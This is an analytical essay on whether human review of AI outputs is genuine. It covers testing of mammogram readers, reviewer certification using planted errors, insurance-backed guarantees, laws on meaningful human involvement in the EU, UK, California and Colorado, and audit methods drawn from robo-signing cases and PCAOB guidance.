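### PERFORMS and the readers of mammograms

Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS. Twice a year, readers receive a set of 60 cases with far more difficult cancers than they would meet in ordinary screening (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*).

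The scores reflect experience. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) reports that 59 newcomers detected about 72% of the cancers in one set, while 726 more experienced readers averaged 86%.

PERFORMS test scores are also somewhat related to results in the clinic. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their screening records. They divided the readers into four groups by whether they were high or low at detecting cancers and at clearing healthy women. Both groups with high cancer detection scored better on PERFORMS than the group that was low on both measures. The differences were statistically significant, but the reported statistics imply that the grouping accounts for only about 4% of the variation in test scores.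 The relationship may be stronger than this, because dividing readers into four groups discards much of the detail. *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2018) reports that an earlier regional study found a strong correlation for cancer detection.

PERFORMS is also used for teaching. In October 2021 its organisers offered an optional set to help readers recognise harmless features, because too many healthy women were being recalled. Among 317 readers who took the regular tests before and after, the recall rate fell significantly. A lower recall rate is an improvement only if readers don't miss more cancers, and volunteers may have been unusually keen to improve.

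In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Chen, Taib and colleagues compared a commercial AI system with 552 readers on the same 120 PERFORMS examinations. At the developer's recommended setting, the system found 84% of the cancers, compared with an average of 90% for the readers, a difference that could be due to chance. It correctly cleared 89% of the breasts without cancer, compared with 76% for the readers. Using the same cases makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how well a reader would catch the system's mistakes. To measure that, researchers would have to show readers the system's wrong answers.

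### Credentials for people who review AI outputs

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people. It covers areas including impartiality, exam security and certificate renewal. It does not specify what a reviewer of AI outputs should be able to do, so an organisation can comply with the standard and still certify reviewers on knowledge alone.

Well-known credentials in AI governance test knowledge. For example, candidates for the International Association of Privacy Professionals' Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate take a multiple-choice exam. What they learn may help them design a good review process, but passing doesn't show that they could find a wrong amount in an insurance decision.

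There seems to be no generally accepted test of how well people find errors in AI outputs, though individual employers or professions may have their own. In March 2026, Gaube and colleagues listed who is qualified to oversee AI as a question researchers still need to answer. Ghanem proposes that organisations regularly measure how many planted faults a reviewer can find without AI help.

A test without AI help would not show whether people give up correct answers after seeing an AI system's wrong ones. Participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound trial did this, and they might have passed such a test and still been poor reviewers. A certificate for reviewing AI outputs should therefore also test people while they can see the system's wrong answer.

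### Losing the skill to review

A certificate can go out of date because people lose skills they no longer use. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who were experienced in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study was observational, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients, may explain part of the decline.

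Birdsong and colleagues argued that readers of smears needed a test only every five years, because no evidence showed that their ability declined within one year. They were writing about people who examine slides regularly. Reviewers who mostly approve AI drafts may rarely work through a case from the beginning, so the argument applies less well to them. Ghanem recommends scheduled practice without AI. Bauer (2026) points out in *Insuring the Fallback* that no study has measured how a reviewer's catch rate depends on practice, so nobody yet knows how much is enough.

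### Insuring preserved skill

Bauer suggests that a company could certify its people's ability to catch AI mistakes by promising to pay customers when its people miss one. The promise costs less for a company that has kept this ability, so customers can treat the promise as evidence of it.

In Bauer's illustrative figures, an AI system fails in 25% of jobs, and customers can prove 60% of the failures that nobody catches. A skilled company catches 84% of the failures and an unskilled one 17%. If each promises $10,000 for every proven failure, the promise costs the skilled company about $240 per job and the unskilled one about $1,240. If customers will pay, say, $600 more for a job with this guarantee, the skilled company gains by offering it and the unskilled one loses.

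Customers will believe the promise only if the company can pay, so it may need insurance. But insurance can make the promise a weaker signal of skill. Suppose both companies insure 60% of the promise with an insurer that can't tell them apart and charges them the same premium. The skilled company's advantage then falls from about $1,000 per job to $400. Both companies could raise the promise to $25,000 without risking more of their own money, but that would only restore the original advantage. If the insurer instead audits training logs, drills and staffing, and charges each company for its true risk, the advantage at $25,000 grows to about $2,500.

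In the model, an insurer acting alone has no reason to pay for such an audit, because it either earns more by overcharging skilled companies or gains nothing from the audit. Bauer therefore recommends a standard for disclosing how insurers check their clients, so that a company could pay for a thorough audit and show customers that it had done so. The question has become more practical because some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026, and other insurers have started to sell dedicated AI cover.

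The paper is theoretical. It shows that such a guarantee could separate skilled companies from unskilled ones, but not that companies would offer it. Better AI also makes the guarantee less useful, because it improves the unskilled company's results and so shrinks the difference between the two. Eventually, only very valuable jobs justify the cost of the guarantee.

Although Bauer describes the pledge as a certificate of skill, it would also reflect engagement, because a company pays for every proven failure its staff let through, whether they lacked the skill to find it or never looked. Customers would learn how well the company as a whole catches mistakes, but nothing about Anna herself.

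### A worked certificate for one reviewer

Suppose Anna's company wants to certify claims handlers who each review 100 AI drafts a day. It considers a 90% catch rate good and a 60% catch rate unacceptable.

For the entry test, candidates review 120 drafts at their normal pace, with the AI system's recommendation visible. Forty of the drafts contain mistakes the system has made, and experts have confirmed that the other 80 are correct. To pass, a candidate must find at least 34 of the errors and reject no more than four of the correct drafts. A candidate who typically catches 90% of errors would find enough errors to pass about 90% of the time, one who catches 80% would do so about 29% of the time, and one who catches 60% almost never would. Candidates who fail can retake the test once with new drafts.

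Once Anna has passed, the software has a 1% chance of replacing each draft in her queue with one that contains a planted error. The company scores these errors in blocks of twenty, which take about a month to accumulate. The next block begins immediately, so she can never conclude that the month's test is over.

The company could suspend anyone who misses five or more errors in a block. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors has only a 4% chance of missing that many in any one month, but over a year the company would suspend about 41% of reviewers this good.

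A fairer rule is partly based on the American system. After one bad block, Anna keeps working, but a colleague rechecks every draft she approves. The company also gives her an announced test with similar errors to find out whether she lacks the skill or has been short of time or attention. It suspends her only if the next block is bad too.

| True catch rate | Chance of a bad block | Suspended within a year, after one bad block | Suspended within a year, after two in a row |
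|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 3% | less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% | 41% | 2% |
| 80% | 37% | more than 99% | 73% |
| 60% | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The second rule takes a little longer to remove a poor reviewer. It would suspend someone with a catch rate of 60% within three months about 95% of the time, and a colleague would start rechecking that person's work after the first bad block. If the company considers a catch rate of 80% acceptable, it could define a bad block as seven or more misses, which would reduce the yearly chance of suspending a reviewer at that rate from 73% to about 7%.

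If 190 of the company's 200 handlers catch 90% of errors and the other ten catch 60%, then even with a 2% risk for each good handler, the company will suspend about four good handlers in a year along with all ten poor ones. More than a quarter of those suspended will therefore be good reviewers, so anyone suspended should be able to return by passing a fresh entry test. The company also needs a limit on false alarms, and that limit would add its own risk of suspending someone unfairly.

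A certificate should state how many planted errors the reviewer caught, out of how many, and what types they were, not just that the reviewer passed. A reviewer who catches 108 of 120 planted errors over six months probably has a true catch rate between 83% and 95% for those types. When an update to the AI system changes the mistakes it typically makes, the company should replace the planted errors and start a new record.

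The 2% figure assumes that all planted errors are equally difficult and that one bad month doesn't make another more likely. If a block contains harder errors, everyone's scores will fall, so the company should compare Anna's score with her colleagues' before acting. Her bad months may also have a common cause, such as a backlog that lasts all winter. Two bad blocks in a row would then be much more likely than calculated, and the company should reduce her workload before it considers suspending her.

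## What the law accepts as genuine human review

If a regulator or court asks Anna's company to prove that a person reviewed its decisions, a log of approvals may not be enough. Several laws now distinguish genuine reviews from nominal ones, though they differ in who has to prove what. None of the laws below sets a minimum catch rate, so a company can comply without measuring how many errors its reviewers find.

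Ben is a useful test case for these laws. Suppose he still reads nothing but has improved his paperwork. He has passed a course on AI errors, and his job description lets him overrule the AI system. He opens every document in a file, leaves it on his screen for ten minutes, and has a language model write a specific reason for each decision. He also rejects a few drafts at random.

### Token involvement under EU data protection law

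Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

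Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company avoids the duties it imposes if a person takes a real part in the decision. This gives the company a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer does nothing.

European data protection authorities say in their guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, that a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

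Ben has the authority and the competence, but he fails the last condition because he considers no data. His company's files suggest otherwise. The GDPR requires companies to demonstrate that they comply, and Ben's paperwork would look like good evidence of compliance. The guidelines describe rubber-stamping accurately, but an investigator would still have to detect it.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much a credit score influenced the outcome rather than who formally made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know more about her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German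 court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Under a narrower reading, Article 22 of the GDPR would not have applied to SCHUFA, and the bank could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

If courts applied the same reasoning to an AI system that a company runs itself, Ben's written reasons would carry little weight. An investigator would compare the system's drafts with his final decisions and find that they nearly always match. But Anna's decisions would match just as often, although she reads every file. A high rate of agreement shows that the company depends heavily on the AI system, which may be enough to justify protecting the customer, but it does not show that the reviewers are careless.

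Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers on suspicion of fraud and said that employees in its risk team had made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or knowledge, and nothing indicated that they had discussed the suspicions with the drivers in person.

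Uber lost because its evidence was thin, not because anyone proved that its employees had skipped the files. Ben's company could easily have filled the first gap in that evidence with his certificate. A conversation is harder to invent, because the driver would know that it never took place. Ben could still ignore what the driver told him, but someone outside the company could confirm that they had spoken.

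### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (using personal data to assess or predict things about someone). The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

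The Act allows solely automated decisions in more situations than the GDPR does, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Companies must still tell people about these decisions and offer them human intervention. A British company therefore loses less by admitting that a machine decided, so it has less reason to employ someone like Ben for show.

Under the UK regulator's guidance on AI, written before the Act, reviewers should weigh up and interpret the AI system's recommendation and consider all the available input data as well as other factors. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated.

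This is fairer to Anna than a test based on agreement alone, because she can explain her decisions. Ben's written reasons would probably satisfy anyone who only read them, but an investigator who questioned him about yesterday's files would judge much better whether he had really reviewed them.

### California's three conditions

California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027 and resemble the European approach. They apply only if a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, "human involvement" has three parts:

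- The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output.
- The reviewer must review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
- The reviewer must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Only the second requirement describes engagement, and Ben doesn't meet it. But his records suggest that he does, as they do under the GDPR, and if the business convinces the regulator of this, the rules don't apply. The business then doesn't have to explain the system to applicants beforehand. It also doesn't have to let them choose another process or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, which the regulations otherwise require, with some exceptions for hiring and admissions.

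### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado makes it harder for an employer to rely on a reviewer's presence. The state passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules, and also applies to small companies and nonprofits. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, housing, insurance and health care.

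The statutory definition quoted in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) requires that the tool's output be more than a trivial factor in the decision and that it affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people or recommending what to do. The law excludes tools used solely to summarise, translate, draft or organise information for human review.

Nobody can observe whether a score influenced a recruiter, so the rules that Colorado adopted on 19 November 2026 start with whether the recruiter saw the score, which is easier to establish. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Colorado presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the tool produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed it before or during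 the decision.

An employer can rebut Colorado's presumption that AI scores mattered with evidence about the person who made the decision. In an example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no such evidence. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, warns that "a human made the final call" is not a rebuttal by itself.

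The table lists the kinds of evidence Staney reports, and how Ben could supply each without reading a file.

| Evidence the employer can offer | How Ben could supply it |
|---|---|
| Independent review of substantial other information | Open the documents and have a language model write notes on them |
| Enough time for that review | Leave the documents open |
| Authority to conduct his own review | Show his job description |
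| Expertise in the subject | Show his certificate |
| A decision that went against the AI output | Reject some outputs at random |

Rushed reviewers would fare worse than Ben. The requirement that reviewers have enough time, which was in neither version the Department put forward in August, gives investigators a use for time logs. An employer with review times like those in Cigna's internal documents could hardly argue that its staff had the time reasonably necessary.

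Human review in the hiring example is also harder to fake than it appears in the table, because candidates know whether an interview took place, just as Uber's drivers knew whether anyone had spoken to them. When a claims handler works only from documents, nobody outside the process can confirm the review in this way.

The last row of the table is weak evidence even for honest reviewers, because an AI output can influence a decision that differs from it. For example, if an AI system recommends a credit limit of $1,000, a loan officer might approve $1,500 but would have offered $5,000 without seeing the recommendation.

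### What counts as a trivial factor

The Department's August notice offered two definitions of a trivial factor. Under the first, an output would be trivial only if its effect on the outcome was trifling or incidental, no matter how much other evidence the reviewer considered. Under the second, it could be trivial if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. The business lobby preferred the second, and the Department used it in its revised October draft.

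Under the rejected version, one way to rebut the presumption would have been to show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before the AI output was available. This is the more convincing form of proof, because the decision-maker could not have copied the output. Employers may still be able to use this evidence, since the October draft also accepted other records made at the time of the decision.

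But Ben could enter a guess before he sees the score. Colorado's presumption concerns how much the machine contributed, and the score would have had no influence on his guess, even though he had examined nothing.

An employer benefits considerably from rebutting the presumption, because the tool then falls outside the law for that decision. The rejected candidate doesn't receive the detailed disclosure and has no right under this law to a human review. So if Ben's paperwork is good enough, it also removes a second check that might have exposed him.

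### The right to a human review in Colorado

When a covered tool has influenced a decision against someone, the employer must send a disclosure within 30 days that explains the tool's role. The person can then ask for a human to review the decision. According to Staney, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45 days, without help from AI.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* addressed the right to human review, though the Department revised the rules before adopting them. Under that draft, the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Managers may not steer the reviewer or retaliate. The reviewer needs training in accuracy and objectivity, and enough knowledge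 of the subject to recognise when more evidence would help.

The draft defined a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome, and added that a full reversal indicates a meaningful review. This is sensible, but the draft offered no equivalent sign for a review that confirms the original decision.

The complaint determined what the reviewer had to examine. In one of the draft's examples, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because of recorded rule violations, but an investigation has already cleared the tenant of some of them. The reviewer would have to consider the tenant's evidence, because checking that the software worked would achieve nothing. In another example, a shop's AI system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer finds that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the limit, and need not look any further. This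 would count as a "meaningful human review" even though nobody examined the underlying evidence.

The right applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The draft listed seven factors for deciding this, including the harm to the person, the cost of the review and the supply of qualified reviewers. It presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as housing, unless the employer proved otherwise with specific evidence.

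The draft also told employers to record details including the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, and a written justification for the result. The justification had to refer to the evidence in the case, not to the AI system's general logic. But the record of evidence covered only what was available to the reviewer. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of comments filed in October, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asks for records made at the time that show what the reviewer "actually considered".

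That would be an improvement, though Ben could still claim to have considered everything. He might also still be able to use a language model to write his justification, because the draft banned help from automated decision-making technology, which excludes tools used solely to summarise or draft text for human review. A regulator could argue that using a model to write the reasons for a decision goes beyond drafting, but the draft did not settle this.

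The second reviewer has some advantages over the first. The person affected can point out what is wrong, and an AI recommendation is not supposed to guide the review. However, the reviewer usually knows the first decision, and only people who ask for a second review get one.

### Objections from business and consumer groups

The October draft presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. Business groups argued that this presumption applies even to careful reviewers. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that it "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool would always fall under the presumption, so employers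 would have less reason to pay for human review.

Crenshaw is right about the inference. In the earlier example of verdicts entered in advance, Anna agreed with the AI system in about three-quarters of cases without having seen its answers. But a presumption can be useful even if it is often wrong, because it determines who has to produce the evidence. This matters because a rejected applicant has only a letter, while the employer controls the files, the logs and the staff.

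The Chamber's alternative would be easier for Ben to satisfy. Crenshaw proposed a test based on the reviewer's authority, knowledge of the subject, independent review of information, and ability to approve, change or reject the result. Of these, only independent review concerns what the reviewer did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's earlier *Comment on Colorado ADMT* included the *authority* to review relevant information among its suggested signs of meaningful involvement, and Ben has that authority whether or not he uses it.

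The technology industry's main complaint was that Colorado's rules cover too much. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) pointed out that California has a much higher threshold, regulating only tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions. For a company operating in both states, a recruiter's involvement may exempt its software from California's rules but not from Colorado's.

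Lenders worried more about the timetable. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026) warned in September that businesses might have two months or less between the final rules and the start date to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to the primary evidence and set up records. The complaint is reasonable, since the rules came out six weeks before they were due to take effect. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months and noted that the Department had published no estimate of the cost.

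Financial firms also wanted fewer decisions to qualify almost automatically for human review. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, asked Colorado to limit "basic human need" to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to clarify that it excludes lending. Being refused a mortgage can leave someone without a home, so lending may be hard to separate from shelter.

Consumer groups feared the opposite problem. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft a positive step but said it left deployers too many ways to evade responsibility. EPIC's Kara Williams told the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility for harm. Ben's paperwork illustrates this concern, because records made by his own employer could put a tool outside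 the law's scope.

The two sides are worried about different mistakes. One is that the presumption will sometimes cover a tool that had no effect on a careful reviewer, so the employer has to send a disclosure and perhaps repeat a decision. The other is that an employer will sometimes rebut the presumption for a tool that determined the outcome, and the applicant then loses the chance to find out. The second mistake seems worse for any one person, but it is much harder to detect, so most early complaints will probably be about the first.

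### Enforcement in Colorado

Only Colorado's Attorney General can enforce the law, and the people it protects get no new right to sue. According to the National Law Review, companies must keep compliance records for at least three years and have a conditional 60-day period to correct violations. In practice, an employer will decide for itself whether it has rebutted the presumption, and perhaps nobody will check its reasoning unless the Attorney General investigates.

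For now, the Attorney General can't enforce the law. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and on 27 April 2026 the court suspended enforcement at the request of both sides. Under the order, xAI could file a new motion or an amended complaint if necessary within 28 days after the state issued final rules or replaced the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Another National Law Review article argues that the replacement made many of xAI's claims irrelevant by removing the duties on algorithmic discrimination that were central to the case.

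Staney reported on 3 December that the suspension would last until two weeks after the judge's decision, and that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. The start date of 1 January has not changed. Employers who wait for the decision would have to document earlier reviews after the fact, and those records would be far less convincing.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the conditions for human oversight rather than setting a test for who made a particular decision. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with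 the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

Ben would have little trouble under the Act. It names automation bias, which most other laws leave out, but an overseer can know about the bias and still approve everything. A regulator might argue that a system isn't under effective oversight if its overseers never read anything, but would need evidence that the Act does not require, such as results from tests with planted errors. Technical standards may add detail.

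The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where the rule would be disproportionate. If each person catches 80% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, the two together catch 96%, but they catch none if neither examines the matches.

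A recital in the Act that explains the rule suggests that it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. Two people like Ben would therefore leave the same log as two careful reviewers. The Act requires separate checks but doesn't forbid the second person from knowing the first one's verdict, so the second check may be no more independent than most of the hospital nurses' double checks were.

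The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Anna's employer might not have to comply even then, because the list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not the handling of ordinary car or home claims.

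### Insurance denials that only a clinician can make

Several US states have stricter rules for health insurance, where a wrong denial can delay treatment. These rules require a person to make the decision, rather than just be involved in it. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must decide what is medically necessary after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

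A 2025 Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, human or automated. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". The word "partly" creates the same difficulty as in Colorado, since a doctor who sees a recommendation to deny may not know how much it affected the decision.

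These laws describe the examination more precisely than general laws do. If California requires a doctor to consider a patient's history, and that history exists only in a file the doctor never opened, the access log is strong evidence of a violation. Signing denials in batches, as a former Cigna doctor described, would be very hard to defend under such a rule.

A doctor with Ben's habits would be harder to catch. The log would show an open file, a plausible amount of time and a specific reason, and the doctor's licence would be genuine. If a patient appealed and won, that would show only that the denial was wrong. Careful doctors make wrong decisions too, so a regulator would need to look at many of this doctor's cases before concluding anything about whether the doctor reads the files.

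## How auditors can check that an organisation's reviews are real

Anyone who suspects that a company's reviewers approve work without checking it has to investigate many approvals, which is something auditors do routinely. They start from the fact that signing an approval takes almost no effort, even when the signer swears to have checked the work.

### Robo-signing in American foreclosures

In many US states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home. Lenders usually proved the debt with an affidavit, in which an employee swore that they knew from the company's records how much the borrower owed. After house prices collapsed in the late 2000s, lenders needed huge numbers of affidavits, and some employees did little but sign them, a practice journalists called robo-signing.

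In October 2010 the inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD OIG) began reviewing the five largest companies that serviced federally insured mortgages, according to its *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012). American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers* reported that one Ally employee routinely signed 400 affidavits a day without reviewing the supporting documents. Bank of America judged its staff partly on volume and expected up to 50 documents an hour, according to National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans*. Over an eight-hour day, both rates allow 72 seconds per document. A comment on Credit Slips' *HUD Inspector General fills in some details on robo-signing and other abuses* (2012) quotes a passage about a manager who looked for her own name on each document and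 then signed, finishing 100 in half an hour or less.

These people swore to knowledge they didn't have, but the figures could still have been right, so the inspectors checked for documents supporting the figures in 36 of JPMorgan Chase's cases. American Banker reported that the bank had documentation of the amount owed in only four of them, and that the amount was inaccurate in three of those. The sample is too small to give an error rate for the whole bank, but it suggests that even a conscientious signer would often have had nothing to check the figure against.

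The banks could have found the problem by counting the documents each person signed. Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* describes a shipping log in which a Bank of America manager recorded 67,908 signed documents over two years, including two on which she notarized her own signature. But the practice became a scandal only after homeowners' lawyers questioned signers under oath about what they did before they signed. In February 2012 the five companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of the money was for relief to borrowers.

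### Lawyers who certify their filings

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Some lawyers now sign briefs that cite cases invented by an AI system. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for such a brief, and some judges began to require a separate statement about the use of AI. The extra statement is weak protection, because a lawyer who signs a filing without checking it can also sign the statement without checking.

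Courts still receive AI-invented material despite sanctions. The researcher Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public list of court decisions about such material, had counted several hundred by late 2025. The count is rising, but that could happen even if sanctions make lawyers more careful. If ten times as many lawyers use AI and each is half as likely to file an invented case, the number of bad filings still rises fivefold. To measure the effect of sanctions, somebody would have to check a random sample of filings, including those that no opponent challenged.

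An invented case in a legal brief is much better evidence of a skipped check than most errors that get past review, because looking up a citation takes a minute or two and needs little skill. Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a European Commission forum, cites briefs from the prestigious law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that referred to cases that don't exist. The post concludes that if such careful lawyers can't catch AI errors, no human review process can, but it gives no evidence that anyone at the firm looked the cases up.

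An organisation can use an uncorrected draft even after a reviewer has found its errors. In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found the invented authorities in an AI draft and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft was filed anyway. Hopkins uses the case in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* to argue that "human review" can refer to several safeguards. The reviewer must be able to see what matters and have a way to verify it, and the approval must stay attached to the version that the organisation uses. If the lawyer's account is true, the last of these safeguards failed.

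In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, another of Hopkins's cases, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and then contacted the transcriber, who had never certified the documents. An auditor can check a signature in the same way, by consulting a second source and asking the named reviewer what they did.

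### Blaming the person who signed

Penalising signers can be unfair if they had no real chance of catching the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure and protect the company behind it.

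The objection partly fits the robo-signers. HuffPost reported that management encouraged them to work as they did, and the Chase findings suggest that many lacked the records they needed. But they are partly to blame, because they swore that something was true when they knew they hadn't checked it. The objection fits lawyers less well. A partner who signs a brief can look up the cases and refuse to file, though a junior colleague with ten briefs due by the evening may not be able to do either.

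Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, turns the objection into an audit. People should answer for an outcome only if they had the authority to change it, access to the relevant information, the tools to intervene and enough time. If one of these is missing, the organisation should either supply it or move the responsibility to somebody who has all four. Jarmak's audit has two passes:

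- The auditor takes a real action and tests, with the reviewer's own login and not an administrator's, whether that person can inspect the evidence, reject the action, stop it and reverse it.
- The auditor asks reviewers, managers and users who could have stopped the action at each stage, and compares their answers with the written policy and the system's logs.

Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence behind this method is thin. The method also tests only whether a reviewer could have done the job, so Ben, who has full control over his decisions, would pass whether or not he did it. The audit is still worth doing first, because Anna can't catch errors that her employer has made impossible to see, however much she fears blame.

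### What financial auditors look for beyond a signature

Financial auditors have spent years on nearly the same problem. In many American companies, a manager reviews figures prepared by other people or software to look for anything wrong. Auditors call this a management review control. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of US-listed companies, told auditors in its *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that a sign-off by itself provides "little or no evidence" that such a review works.

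Auditors first test the review's design by asking whether it would catch an important error if a manager carried it out as described. Much depends on what the PCAOB calls precision. A manager who compares revenue for each product line is more likely to notice a mistake than one who looks only at the company's total, and a manager who investigates only very large differences will miss smaller errors that still matter. Auditors also ask whether the manager is competent, whether the review happens often enough, and whether the reports the manager relies on are complete and accurate.

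The second test checks what the manager did. The auditor selects some past reviews, obtains the information the manager used and repeats the analysis. In the PCAOB's example, the head of accounts at each of four branches compares monthly expenses with the forecast and the previous year, and investigates any difference above a set limit. The auditor makes the same comparison and lists the differences the branch should have investigated. The auditor then compares this list with the questions the branch asked, and checks what answers it got and whether it corrected anything.

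Under the guidance, an auditor may not conclude that a review works merely because the final accounts contain no errors, since the figures may have been right from the start. Likewise, if an AI system is usually right, error-free output does not show that the review works. The guidance also requires auditors who test a review in the summer to get further evidence that it still worked at the end of the year. Asking whether anything has changed is rarely enough for a review that depends on judgement. This matters for AI too, because reviewers' habits can change within a year, as the GitHub reviewers' did over about seven months.

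In February 2026 COSO, an American organisation whose framework many companies use for internal control, published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*. According to UWCISA (2026), a University of Waterloo research centre, the guidance's options range from repeating the AI system's work in full when the risk is high to checking a sample when it is low. The guidance also calls for human review of data that the AI system extracted with low confidence, and for documented approval of changes to prompts, according to Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI*. Changing a prompt may change which errors an insurer's handlers face, so the insurer's auditor should ask for those approvals as well.

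### An audit of one approval process

Suppose an auditor applies the PCAOB's two tests to Anna and Ben's company, where an AI system drafts decisions on car repair claims. The written procedure tells handlers to compare each draft with the invoice, the policy and the accident report. They must query the garage or the customer if the draft differs from the invoice by more than $50, if the accident happened within a week of the policy's start or end, or if the accident doesn't explain one of the repairs.

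The auditor first checks the design of the review. If the limit were $1,000 instead of $50, a handler could follow the procedure perfectly and still miss most overpayments. The auditor also finds that the AI system that wrote the draft wrote the invoice summary that handlers see. If the system misreads the total, the mistake will appear in both the summary and the draft, and the handler will find no difference. The rest of the audit isn't worth doing until the company gives handlers the original invoice.

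After handlers have worked with the original invoices for some months, the auditor randomly picks 60 of each handler's decisions and works through the files without looking at the handler's notes. The table shows hypothetical results.

| In 60 files per handler | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Files that required a query | 9 | 9 |
| Of those, files in which the handler raised it | 8 | 2 |
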